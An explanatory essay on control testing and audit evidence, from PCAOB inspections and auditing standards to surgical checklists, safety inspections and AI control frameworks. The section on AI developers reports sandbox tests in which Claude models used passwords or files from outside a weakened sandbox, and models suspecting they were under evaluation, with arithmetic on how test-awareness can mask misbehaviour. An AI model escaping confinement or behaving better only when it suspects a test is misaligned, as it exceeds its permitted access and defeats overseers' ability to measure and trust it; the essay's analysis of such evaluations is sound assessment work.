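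Doxey and colleagues consider the objection that an auditor who signs everything without doing any work will usually be right, because most accounts are correct. They answer that such an auditor will prove inaccurate over time, but that could take a long while. If 2% of accounts are wrong, an auditor who signs ten sets unread has an 82% chance of a perfect record. They also asked audit committee members to choose between imaginary auditors, and described each auditor's accuracy by the results of the last ten audits. A perfect score on ten audits would hardly distinguish a good auditor from one who did no work.

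Accuracy is more informative across the whole market, where there are thousands of accounts. But it reflects the work of companies' accountants as well as their auditors, and it leaves out undiscovered errors. Doxey and colleagues cite a survey in which no executive admitted to accounting fraud when asked directly. An indirect method that hid individual answers suggested that 12.4% of companies had committed it within five years, though the margin of error around that estimate stretched from about 1% to 24%.

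Inspection results are somewhat related to the accuracy of the accounts. In *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?*, Aobdia used confidential data on individual audits and found that clients were more likely to restate their accounts when inspectors had judged the audit deficient. But five of the fifteen measures of audit quality that academics use had no significant link with inspection results. An inspection finding is best read as evidence that the auditor might have missed an error if there had been one, which is useful to know even when the accounts are right.

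Comparing the rate across years is harder, because it depends on two things:

published rate = share of inspected audits with serious gaps × share of those gaps that inspectors find and publish.

The rise from 16% to 36% between 2010 and 2013 followed an order for inspectors to look harder, so it probably reflects a change in the inspections more than a change in the audits. The drop from 20% to 8% in 2025 could likewise reflect less searching inspections. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) argues that the drop is suspicious. If earlier trends had continued, the 2025 rate would have been 14% to 17%. The author had Anthropic's model Claude calculate the odds that the drop was due to chance, which came to 1 in 14,000, and checked the result.

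This nearly rules out luck, but it can't show whether the audits got better, the inspectors became more lenient or the selected audits were easier. The author suspects the inspectors became more lenient. The SEC had replaced all but one member of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget and staff. When the rate fell in 2024, the PCAOB published a study of the reasons, but it published no such study for the much larger fall in 2025. The four firms' reports are also dated up to nine weeks apart, which might mean that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings. The author admits this is speculation, because the law keeps the process secret.

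Some of the improvement is probably real. The rate had already fallen from 26% to 20% under the previous board. Ernst & Young, whose rate dropped from 28% to 5%, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. A rate of 8% is also less remarkable given that the rate was 12% in 2020, before it reached 26% in 2022 and 2023. To find out how much of the improvement is real, the PCAOB could ask a second team to inspect a random sample of the same audits without seeing the first team's findings.

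### Testing controls at an AI developer

An assessor of an AI developer can also test at different depths. Take the rule that every model version needs a signed evaluation report before release:

| Depth of test | What the assessor does | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the policy | Checks that the rule covers every release and names who must sign | Whether anyone follows it |
| Inspecting logs | Matches each release to a signed report on the same version | Poor evaluations, and releases missing from the log |
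| Running the system | Tries to release an unsigned version, and repeats part of the evaluation | Behaviour that appears only outside the test |

Sampling helps less here than with payments, because a developer makes few major releases. Suppose it made eight last year and followed the rule every time. An assessor who checks all eight knows that the developer followed the rule all year, but eight clean results are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 31% in future releases. (The rule of three gives 38%, but it is inaccurate for such small samples.) The assessor can't ask for 300 releases, so the only way to learn more is to test each one more deeply.

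An assessor can run as many trials on an AI model itself as time and money allow. In November 2026, Anthropic published results from tests in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to confine a model. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security) reports that the new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Claude Mythos 5.

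This is a deep test of operation. Like a false invoice in the payment queue, the weakened sandbox gave each model an opportunity to do the wrong thing. One model did so more than twelve times as often as another from the same developer, which an assessor could not have learned by reading the developer's policies. But the gap between 3.1% and 3.3% is almost no evidence that those two models differ. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference that small, Anthropic would have needed about 120,000 scenarios for each model.

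The figures also don't measure how often the models would leave a sandbox in ordinary use. Anthropic weakened the barrier on purpose, so the rates should be lower where the barrier is sound. They could be higher in situations the test designers didn't think of.

Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in one of its own tests, a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

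A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *s* be the share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test, *a* its rate of bad behaviour in those scenarios, and *b* its rate in the others. The measured rate is then

*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*.

If suspicion makes no difference, *a* and *b* are equal and the measured 3.1% is right for both. But if the model suspects a test in 90% of scenarios and behaves perfectly in all of them, it must misbehave in 31% of the remaining scenarios to produce the same overall rate. This is an extreme case with an invented value for *s*, but the measured rate alone can't rule it out. Running more scenarios of the same kind wouldn't rule it out either, because they would only measure the same mixture more precisely.

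People also behave differently when they expect a check. In *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, Aobdia and Petacchi studied large audit firms' inspections of their own staff, which are often predictable. Audit teams put extra effort into the audits that their firm went on to inspect, and this improved their chance of a good rating. Teams that got a good rating then returned to their earlier level of effort, while teams that got a bad one worked harder on the same client in later years. The inspections therefore did some good, but a good rating overstated how hard a team normally worked.

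The PCAOB tries to avoid this problem by choosing some audits at random and inspecting them only after the auditor has finished. An assessor of an AI developer could similarly sample logs of real use at random. A model can't easily adapt to this test, because the task contains no sign of whether anyone will read the log later. But serious failures may be too rare to appear in a sample, and users' privacy may limit what the assessor can read. A sensible assessor would therefore combine logs with staged tests. They would also report results separately for scenarios in which the model did and did not say it suspected a test, though this separation is imperfect because a model may suspect a test without saying so.

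### Graded levels of assurance

A control audit of a public company offers a single level of assurance. A reader of a clean report can't tell whether the auditor looked at 25 signatures or reconstructed 25 reviews. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors of the most advanced AI developers state how rigorous their audits were. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, which range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification designed to hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

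Such a scale would help a customer or regulator compare two clean reports. It would also let a government require deeper testing where a failure would do more harm, instead of the same testing for every developer. But the levels alone wouldn't show which developer is safer, because they describe only the audit. A developer that passes a shallow audit may be safer than one that passes a deep audit.

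Someone would also have to check that auditors had done the work their stated level requires. Accounting auditors have followed one detailed standard for years and know that inspectors may read their files. The PCAOB still found that they had insufficient evidence in 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024. AI auditors with no inspector would have less reason to be thorough, particularly if the developer chooses and pays them.

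Protecting against a deceptive developer is also different from protecting against a deceptive model. An auditor with full access to staff, records and computers can find out whether managers are hiding bad results, but still can't be sure that a model behaves in real use as it does under test, because even an honest developer may not know.

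## Whether more controls mean fewer failures

Auditors who test more controls report more weaknesses, but researchers have not shown that companies then make fewer errors. The best evidence comes from 2007, when the PCAOB told auditors to concentrate on the largest risks instead of testing almost everything. Audits became cheaper, and auditors gave clean reports to more of the companies whose accounts later proved wrong. Restatements fell anyway, though several other things changed in the same years. Lists of AI controls are growing quickly, and there is even less evidence about how long they should be.

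### Why lists grow

Most controls are added to a checklist after a failure. After the savings and loan crisis, Congress passed a 1991 law that made auditors of large banks examine the controls behind the accounts. The SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors* says Congress later modelled Section 404 on that law. Similarly, when a company's clerk pays a fake supplier, the finance chief adds a check on new suppliers, and hardly anyone objects to a rule that would have prevented a real loss.

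Removing an item from a checklist is harder than adding one. A check that has caught nothing in five years may be useless, or it may be deterring clerks from cheating. A manager who deletes it saves colleagues a little time, but takes the blame if a false invoice gets through a month later.

Overlapping frameworks also make control lists longer. A software company that sells to banks, hospitals and government agencies may have to satisfy a different list for each, and the lists often describe the same safeguard in different words. Its staff may find it easier to keep every version of a control than to persuade three assessors that one is enough.

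Assessors have a reason to favour long lists, because people seldom blame them for testing unnecessary controls but do blame them for skipping one. In May 2005 the PCAOB urged auditors to start from the largest risks, but many did not. Richards (2006), then president of the Institute of Internal Auditors, reported a survey of internal audit chiefs at 131 organisations. Only 46% thought their outside auditor had worked this way in the second year of control audits. One common explanation was that auditors gave the advice less weight because it was informal guidance, not part of the standard. About a third said bringing PCAOB inspections into line with the guidance would do much to reduce audit costs. The survey is weak evidence, because only about one in ten of those invited replied and the institute wanted outside auditors to rely more on its members' work.

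### Two auditing standards

Auditing Standard No. 2, which the PCAOB issued in 2004, required auditors to perform a "walkthrough" of every major class of transactions in each important process, following a transaction from its start until it appeared in the accounts. A company that sold through shops, a website and distributors might need three walkthroughs for sales alone.

The first audits turned up many problems, most of them small. *Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Costs and Remediation of Deficiencies* (2005), which the four largest audit firms commissioned from Charles River Associates, covered 90 of their clients among the 1,000 largest US companies. Clients and their auditors found an average of 348 control deficiencies per company, of which the company fixed 271 before year-end. About 6,900 remained across the sample, and five of those, or about one in 1,400, were material weaknesses.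 Some of the deficiencies fixed before year-end may also have been serious, but nobody had to grade their severity.

Under the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007), now called AS 2201, auditors start with the financial statements as a whole and the entity-level controls, then work down to the accounts and processes where a material error is reasonably possible. They can skip a control if its failure could not plausibly cause such an error. Suppose a company keeps petty cash at 200 offices. If the total is too small to matter to investors, the auditor can skip the controls over it and spend the time on how the company records sales.

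The new standard also let auditors use methods other than a walkthrough if those methods were as good at showing where errors could arise, and let them make more use of testing by the company's own staff.

### What happened after the change

Compliance costs fell after the reforms, according to a survey of finance executives in an SEC staff study (2009), which had a response rate of about 35%. Among companies subject to the control audit, the average total cost of complying with Section 404 fell by 19%, from $2.87 million to $2.33 million. The part of the audit fee that executives attributed to the control audit fell by 21%, to $652,000. About 63% said the new standard had shortened the control audit, though only 3% reported a large reduction.

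Companies also tested fewer controls in their own assessments. About 49% of respondents reported a decrease and 19% an increase, and the largest companies made the biggest cuts.

Some evidence suggests that auditors used their time better under the 2007 standard than under the 2004 one. *The Regulation of Public Company Auditing* (Doogar, Sivadasan and Solomon, 2010) found that audit fees were in line with clients' fraud risk under the later standard but not the earlier one, and that fees were also lower on average under the later standard. If fees are a fair guide to effort, auditors had begun to work harder where fraud was more likely.

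But auditors reported far fewer weaknesses. DeFond and Lennox found that the Big Four gave adverse control opinions to 10.0% of clients in 2005, 6.3% in 2007 and 1.9% in 2010. Among clients whose accounts later proved materially wrong, the share given adverse opinions fell from 19.9% in 2005 to 3.8% in 2010. This supports Rice and Weber's suspicion that better controls do not explain the whole drop.

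Chiu and Chou (2018), in *Do Both SOX 404 and AS5 Reduce ICFR-Disclosure Errors?*, compared the two standards using companies that were large enough to need the audit throughout 2004 to 2010. Each observation in the table is one company in one year:

| | 2004 standard | 2007 standard |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 4,245 | 5,660 |
| Accounts later restated | 716 (16.9%) | 555 (9.8%) |
| Reported weak controls, among those restated | 204 (28.5%) | 63 (11.4%) |
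| Reported weak controls, among those not restated | 132 (3.7%) | 72 (1.4%) |

Chiu and Chou count a report of weak controls as a false alarm if there is no restatement. This is a little harsh, because a weakness can be real without causing an error. By their measure, the new 2007 standard reduced false alarms but made companies with wrong accounts more likely to call their controls effective. After adjusting for size, losses and other traits, they found that the odds of such a mistaken clean report were about four times as high under the new standard.

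The table also gives a rough test of whether auditors had become better at telling good controls from bad. Companies with wrong accounts reported weak controls 7.6 times as often as other companies under the 2004 standard and 8.0 times as often under the 2007 standard. Warnings were therefore far fewer but distinguished between the two groups about as well as before. This is what one would expect if auditors had raised the threshold for reporting a weakness or examined all controls less closely. If they had moved their effort to the right controls, they should have caught more of the companies with errors, or at least the share they caught should have fallen less.

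The fall in restatements from 16.9% to 9.8% does not show that less testing made accounts more accurate. Errors in the later years had less time to be discovered, and an auditor who overlooks a weak control may also overlook the wrong figure it produced. Still, the clearest loss was in warnings to investors, and the figures give no sign that accounts got worse. Chiu and Chou also cite a 2012 study by Wang and Zhou that found no evidence that audit quality fell under the new standard.

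Investors may not have noticed that loss. SEC staff interviewed 30 users of company accounts, such as lenders and analysts, and most said the benefits of Section 404 had not changed much over time.

### What else changed

The new standard applied to every audited company within about a year, so researchers have no similar group of companies that stayed under the old one. Johnson, Reichelt and Soileau (2023), in *The Impact of PCAOB Auditing Standard No. 5, the PCAOB Inspection Regime*, point out that the change coincided with the Great Recession, when companies had strong reasons to push for lower audit fees. They also note that PCAOB inspections had meanwhile become stricter, which should have led auditors to do more work.

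The reform also changed what auditors had to report. Hamilton (2007) lists a higher threshold for a material weakness among the reform's main features. Some of the fall in adverse opinions may therefore reflect the new definition rather than a change in what auditors found.

Experience alone would have reduced costs. Audit firms expected their clients' total costs to fall by 46% between 2004 and 2005 under the same standard, according to Charles River Associates. Companies were also shortening their lists of "key" controls before the reform. In Richards's survey, the average number that managers identified fell from 824 in the first year to 650 in the second. Compliance Week reported a later Charles River Associates survey in which auditors of larger companies expected to test 540 key controls in the second year, down from 669.

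Interested parties reported these counts, and each organisation decides for itself which controls are "key". But the counts fell by about a fifth in both surveys, which suggests that some of the first lists were longer than the companies thought necessary.

One comparison in the SEC study partly separates the effect of the reforms from the effect of experience. Companies in their second year of control audits paid significantly less if that year came after the reforms. For companies in their first year, the saving was not statistically significant. The reforms probably reduced costs, but mainly for companies that had already set up their controls.

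The shorter list did not have to lead to fewer warnings. Under the same standard, adverse opinions became more common again after 2010, when PCAOB inspectors began to press auditors for better evidence. This suggests that many auditors had used their new freedom to do less work as well as different work.

### Testing many controls or testing a few well

Suppose an assessor has 600 hours. A list of 50 controls allows 12 hours for each, and a list of 300 allows two. The longer list covers more places where something could go wrong, but two hours may only be enough to check signatures.

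The example of the manager who approves a fifth of all payments unread gives an idea of what this costs. A check of 25 signatures had a 40% chance of exposing the problem, while a check that included the manager's queries and notes had a 99% chance. Suppose that the first test takes two hours and the second takes 12, and that ten of the 300 controls have a fault of this kind. On average,

faults found = faults among the controls tested × chance of detecting each one.

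An assessor who tests all 300 controls lightly will find four of the ten faults (10 × 0.4). If the assessor instead tests 50 controls thoroughly, they will find nearly every fault among those 50, but a random 50 will contain only 1.7 of the ten faults on average. To match the light test, the assessor has to choose 50 controls that include four of the faults, 2.4 times as many as chance would give.

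Whether a short list is better therefore depends largely on how well assessors can guess where the faults are. The evidence from accounting is mixed. In Donelson and colleagues' study, auditors had seldom criticised the area where a fraud was under way, but entity-level weaknesses predicted such frauds, which supports starting with entity-level controls. A short list can also be better if the faults differ in importance, because finding one fault in how a company records sales may matter more than finding four in petty cash.

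An assessor can also combine the two methods. Thorough tests of the 30 most important controls would take 360 hours, leaving enough time for light tests of 120 others. If the assessor picks those 120 at random, the organisation cannot know in advance which controls it can safely neglect.

### Controls that fail together

Another argument for more controls is that each one can catch what the others miss. Suppose three controls each miss 10% of failures. If their misses are independent, only 0.1% of failures (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three. A fourth such control would reduce this to 0.01%.

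Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses have one shared cause that defeats every layer at once. That cause alone lets through 1% of failures. If *m* is the share of failures that each layer misses, *c* is the share that all of them miss for the shared reason, and *k* is the number of layers, the share that gets past every layer is approximately

*c* + (*m* − *c*)ᵏ.

With three layers, this is 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 1.07%, more than ten times the figure for independent layers. Adding a fourth layer lowers it only to 1.01%, while halving the probability of the shared cause would lower it to about 0.6%.

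Accounting controls often share a cause of failure. A chief executive who can order staff to ignore one control can usually order them to ignore several. In a small finance department, one overworked accountant may approve payments, check the bank statement and review the month's spending. An assessor would count three controls, but all three could fail in a week when that accountant is ill.

The same can happen at an AI developer that uses one model to grade safety tests, filter harmful outputs and review code. If the model fails to detect a certain kind of problem, all three checks may miss it. A fourth check by the same model would not add much protection.

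### What long lists do well and badly

A long checklist can be most useful at a badly run organisation. *Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Work* (Rittenberg and Miller, 2005) surveyed 171 internal audit managers about the first year under Section 404. The main improvements it reports include the return of basic controls, such as segregation of duties and regular reconciliations, which had eroded as companies cut staff or merged departments. An auditor who tests only the largest risks might assume that a big company has these basics in place, but a fixed list requires someone to check.

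The survey has obvious limits. An internal auditors' foundation published it, one author was a partner at Deloitte, and many respondents were judging work they had taken part in. But their reports of specific improvements are more believable than a general statement that the work was worthwhile.

During the years of exhaustive testing, restatements fell by 14% between 2005 and 2006 at companies subject to Section 404 and rose by 40% at companies not yet covered. The Journal of Accountancy concluded that good controls prevent restatements. However, the first control audits may have exposed many old errors at the covered companies, leaving fewer to correct in 2006. The comparison is also between companies with and without a control audit, so it provides little evidence about how many controls an auditor should test.

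A standard list also makes organisations easier to compare. If two AI developers answer the same 100 questions, a customer can see where their answers differ, whereas two assessors using their own judgement may test different things. But companies' methods did not diverge when they had more discretion after 2007. In the SEC survey, large companies had spent a bigger share of their assessment effort than small ones on testing whether controls worked, but the gap narrowed from 16.5 percentage points to 13.1. Many of the small companies were new to the work, though, and may have been catching up.

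The main drawback of a long checklist is that it takes attention from other work. In Richards's survey, 48% of respondents said that Section 404 took up more than half of their internal audit resources, and 60% said that it had drawn staff away from areas of moderate or high risk. 58% said that outside auditors had tested controls that could not materially affect the accounts. These respondents had an interest in complaining, but Doogar and colleagues found a link between fees and fraud risk after 2007 that is consistent with what they said.

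Long lists also encourage people to complete an item without achieving its purpose. When the PCAOB replaced the 2004 standard, it acknowledged that auditors may have carried out some walkthroughs only to satisfy the requirement. It also dropped a proposed step from the new standard because it feared that detailed instructions would encourage a "checklist approach".

Finally, lists tend to favour controls that leave a record. An assessor can easily show that a manager signed 25 forms, but would find it much harder to show that a board would stand up to a chief executive. Richards complained that the 2004 standard had many examples of how to test controls over individual transactions, but none of how to test company-wide controls instead of some of those. Few of the weaknesses that Donelson and colleagues counted involved audit committees. Most committees may have been good, but auditors would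 also find a weak one hard to document, and awkward to criticise because the committee hires them.

### Lists of controls for AI

AI developers and their customers can already choose from several long lists. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 has 38 controls. The AI Controls Matrix, which an industry body called the Cloud Security Alliance published in 2025, has 243 control objectives. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public collection of research on AI risks, has gathered 831 proposed mitigations from 13 documents:

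| List | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, Annex A (2023) | Controls | 38 |
| AI Controls Matrix (2025) | Control objectives | 243 |
| MIT AI Risk Repository (2025) | Mitigations proposed in 13 documents | 831 |

The Cloud Security Alliance's Cloud Controls Matrix, a list for ordinary cloud computing, grew from 133 controls in version 3 to 197 in version 4, published in 2021. The alliance built its AI list on version 4, keeping the 17 subject areas and adding one on model security. Much of the AI list therefore covers matters such as encryption, staff and data centres, which any cloud company has to manage.

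The three totals measure different things, and adding them together would count many safeguards more than once. An ISO control can be as broad as having a policy on AI, while the alliance often divides a subject into several specific objectives. The MIT researchers recorded proposals from each document separately, so similar ideas appear repeatedly. They sorted the 831 entries into 23 categories, averaging 36 each.

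All three lists cover data management, documentation and incident handling. The alliance has published a mapping between its objectives and the ISO standard, so a developer can often use the same evidence for both. But a mapping shows only that two items are related, and one may require much more than the other. Readers also can't tell from the counts alone how many distinct safeguards the lists contain. The lists differ in what they leave out, too. For example, the MIT collection has categories for board oversight and whistleblower protection, while the alliance goes into much more detail on computer security.

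An assessor with 600 hours could spend nearly 16 hours on each ISO control, but only two and a half on each of the alliance's objectives. The 831 MIT entries would get about 43 minutes each, though nobody is meant to assess a developer against all of them. A developer that adopts both the ISO and the alliance lists must address 281 items, even if far fewer safeguards would satisfy them. Before adding another control, its staff could ask whether it would still work if the existing ones failed.

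## Trials of checklists in medicine, workplaces and computer security

No researcher has assigned accounting controls to companies at random, but some hospitals have introduced checklists in a random order. In a Norwegian trial, complications fell by more than a third after surgeons and nurses began using a checklist. When hospitals across Ontario adopted a similar checklist under government pressure, deaths and complications hardly changed. Random safety inspections have reduced injuries in California workplaces. The evidence on computer security comes mostly from organisations that chose to adopt the controls. Medical checklists also differ from control frameworks because medical staff use them while they work.

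### The surgical checklist

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a 19-item checklist for operating teams to go through aloud. The team stops before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They confirm who the patient is and where to operate, check that any antibiotics were given within the past hour, and count the sponges and needles. They also introduce themselves and discuss what might go wrong.

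Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. Major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% of patients, and deaths in hospital from 1.5% to 0.8%.

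More consistent use of safety steps can explain some of the improvement. At one hospital, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and infections at the site of the operation fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. But at another hospital, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% even though the share of patients who received all six of the safety steps tracked in the study stayed at 94%. The introductions and briefings may have helped there, but the study could not measure how well teams did them. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew they were in a study (the Hawthorne effect).

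Haynes and colleagues had no comparison group, so they could not rule out the effects of other changes during the same months. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, addressed this problem by drawing lots to decide the order in which five surgical departments in two Norwegian hospitals would introduce the checklist. The departments started three to four weeks apart, so the researchers could compare those using the checklist with those still waiting and separate its effect from a general improvement.

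Complications fell from 19.9% of operations to 12.4%. The paper's headline figure of 11.5% leaves out the 27% of later operations in which teams did not complete the checklist. Teams may skip it in emergencies, when complications are also more likely, so the figure for all operations is fairer.

The trial had other weaknesses. Orthopaedic operations rose from 33% of the total before the checklist to 55% afterwards, though adjusting for this and other differences barely changed the result. With only five departments, randomising their order could do little to balance differences between them. The analysis also did not account for patients in the same department having similar results for reasons unrelated to the checklist, so it probably overstated the estimate's precision. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could easily have been due to chance.

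A review of 25 studies, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, describes another trial that randomly assigned 700 patients at an Indian hospital to surgery with or without the checklist. Deaths, bleeding and wound problems were less common in the checklist group, but the total complication rate was no lower. Staff knew which group each patient was in and may have carried habits from one group to the other.

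### Why Ontario saw so little change

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared three months of operations before each hospital adopted one with three months afterwards. Their study covered 101 hospitals, nearly all of those that perform surgery in the province:

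| | Haynes and colleagues | Haugen and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | 8 hospitals in 8 countries | 5 departments in 2 hospitals | 101 hospitals in Ontario |
| Design | Before and after | Random order of introduction | Before and after |
| Number before / after | 3,733 / 3,955 patients | 2,212 / 3,083 operations | 109,341 / 106,370 operations |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 19.9% → 12.4% | 3.86% → 3.82% |
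| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 1.6% → 1.0% | 0.71% → 0.65% |

(The studies counted complications differently, so only the changes are comparable. The Norwegian figure for deaths after the checklist covers only patients whose teams completed it.)

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The surgeon Atul Gawande, who helped to develop the WHO checklist, objects in *When checklists work and when they don't* that the study was too small. Ontario had more than 100,000 operations in each period. Confirming a fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65% would take about 295,000 in each, but detecting a halving of deaths would take only about 6,600. The study therefore rules out an effect as large as the one Haynes and colleagues found, but not a smaller benefit. If the fall in deaths was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in three months, which is a worthwhile benefit from something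 that costs very little.

Gawande also points out that a fifth of the operations were eye surgery, which patients almost never die from. But the death rate fell by much the same proportion in riskier groups, from 1.71% to 1.58% among inpatients and from 4.51% to 4.12% among emergency patients, so including low-risk patients did not hide a large effect.

Another explanation is that many teams did not follow the checklist they were reported to be using. Ontario hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Most had run some educational programme, but the province did not require team training. Harvard patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape told AHRQ, a US government health research agency, that Ontario "fell prey to the belief that checklists are a simple thing". Gawande cites English research in which nearly every hospital reported adopting the checklist, but observers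 found teams following its critical elements in only 9% of cases.

It is harder to show that proper use would have saved more lives. In a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues discuss, teams fully completed the checklist in 39% of operations, and those patients were much less likely to die than patients treated before it was introduced. But patients whose teams skipped it were *more* likely to die than those earlier patients. Skipping a checklist can hardly make an operation more dangerous than having no checklist at all, so the skipped cases probably involved sicker patients or more urgent operations, and the completed cases were probably easier.

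Urbach and colleagues may also have measured Ontario's results too soon. According to Gawande, deaths at US veterans' hospitals began to fall only three months after a programme of checklists and team training started, then kept falling for a year. Scotland spent several years introducing its checklist, with local champions and continuing support. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a review of the research, reports a 36.6% relative fall in Scottish surgical deaths, with no similar trend among other patients. But the checklist was part of a national safety programme, so other parts of the programme may explain some of the fall. The timing argument also fits badly with the original study, in which Haynes and colleagues began collecting their "after" data in the first week of use. Urbach and colleagues tried longer and shorter periods and got similar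 results.

Finally, the effect may never have been large. In *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019), a debate in the BMJ, Urbach and the surgeon Justin Dimick argue that the most striking results come from selected hospitals or patients. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22% at hospitals that completed a voluntary checklist programme, but the programme had no detectable effect statewide. Hospitals that complete such a programme probably differ from those that drop out. Haynes and Gawande, who take the other side, accept that teams with the capacity to improve are the most likely to use a checklist well, but reply that even those teams need a tool.

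The three explanations can all be partly right. The Norwegian trial is good evidence that the checklist can reduce complications when a hospital introduces it carefully. The Ontario results are better evidence of what a government can expect if it tells every hospital to use one.

### Completed on paper and completed in the room

Ontario's hospitals reported the 98% figure themselves. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared a hospital's own checklist records with video of 45 operations in a Copenhagen operating room. A nurse ticked off the hospital's 28-item version of the checklist on a computer. Teams had completed 89% of the items according to these records, but only 47% according to the video.

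The records and the video differed most on the most detailed question. Both showed that the team paused before the first cut in every operation. But 95% of the items in that pause were recorded as complete, while the video showed that 47% were. Half of these pauses lasted about 42 seconds or less.

The researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so they would have missed a nurse who silently checked an allergy. This is a strict test, but much of the checklist's purpose is to get staff to say things aloud. Staff had agreed to be filmed and may be less careful when nobody is recording them. The study covered one operating room, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

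Like the manager's signatures on payments, a complete set of ticks is weak evidence that anyone did the work.

### Infections in intensive care

Many intensive care patients have a central line, a tube placed in a large vein, and bacteria can enter the blood through it. A project in Michigan promoted five practices to prevent these infections: washing hands, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine, covering the patient with full sterile drapes, avoiding riskier insertion sites, and removing lines as soon as possible. *An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU* (2006) reports that the average rate across 103 intensive care units fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of line use to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months.

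England tried to repeat Michigan's result with the Matching Michigan programme, which ran from 2009 to 2011 in more than 200 intensive care units. By the end, the infection rate in adult units was 1.48, almost the same as Michigan's. But the units had joined in four groups, and those still waiting to start were improving as fast as those already taking part. Infections that patients had picked up outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, were also falling just as fast.

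For *Explaining Matching Michigan*, Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013) spent about 910 hours observing intensive care units to find out why the programme had added so little, even though a simple before-and-after study would have made it look like a great success. Of the 17 participating units they visited, one transformed its practices, five strengthened work they were already doing, and 11 made little change. The government had been promoting the same practices since 2007, so most of the advice was not new. Many staff also saw the programme as another order from above, whereas the Michigan units had met regularly and worked as a community.

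The English result concerns what a new programme adds when everyone already knows the list. It doesn't show that clean hands and sterile drapes are useless. Units outside the programme were probably adopting them too, and those waiting to join had heard about it. Dixon-Woods and colleagues also cite a later randomised trial, outside Michigan, in which hospitals using the American programme improved faster than the general trend. Many AI developers may be in the same position as the English units, already doing what a new framework prescribes.

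How hospitals counted infections also mattered. In Michigan, infection specialists from outside the intensive care units were asked to report the rates, while English units chose their own method. According to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, detection and reporting varied substantially between units, and in 2011 a new programme began building a standard national system.

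### Safety inspections at work

The nearest thing to a randomised trial of an outside control audit comes from workplace safety. California's safety regulator randomly chose some workplaces in high-injury industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries than they would otherwise have had, and the cost of injuries was 26% lower. The study found no sign that inspections led to job losses.

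These employers all had to obey the same safety rules, so the study measured the effect of checking, as the threshold studies did for control audits. It found a clear benefit, while those studies found little. One reason may be that injuries are much more common than restatements, which makes a modest effect easier to detect. Inspectors also have more direct power than auditors. They can see that a saw has no guard, order the employer to fit one, and impose a fine.

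Certified safety management systems are closer to the AI frameworks. To obtain a certificate under OHSAS 18001, or its successor ISO 45001, an organisation must show an assessor that it has a process for finding and controlling hazards. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same general approach to AI. Certified workplaces might have fewer injuries because the system works, or because careful employers are more likely to want a certificate. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) found evidence of both: safer US workplaces were more likely to get certified, and their injuries then fell further. But employers chose when to seek the certificate, so a new safety manager, for example, could have led to both the certificate and the later improvement.

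### Security controls and insurance claims

Cyber Essentials, a scheme the UK government launched in 2014, has only five technical controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt security updates, limits on user accounts, and protection against malware. For the basic certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire about itself, and an assessor reviews the answers. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds technical tests.

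The controls are well chosen for common attacks. Researchers at Lancaster University checked them against 200 known weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet, and found that the controls fully or partly countered nearly all of these weaknesses. This is evidence of design effectiveness, but it does not show how many organisations install their updates on time.

The government also promotes the scheme by citing a figure from insurers that organisations with the controls make 92% fewer claims. But the certificates were not assigned at random, so the controls may not explain the whole difference. An organisation that applies for a certificate probably has somebody who takes security seriously, and it may also back up its data and train its staff. Some small organisations receive insurance automatically with their certificate, and may be less likely to claim on a policy they never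 chose. The government's 2024 evaluation does not settle whether the controls caused the difference, because it relied heavily on organisations' opinions of the scheme.

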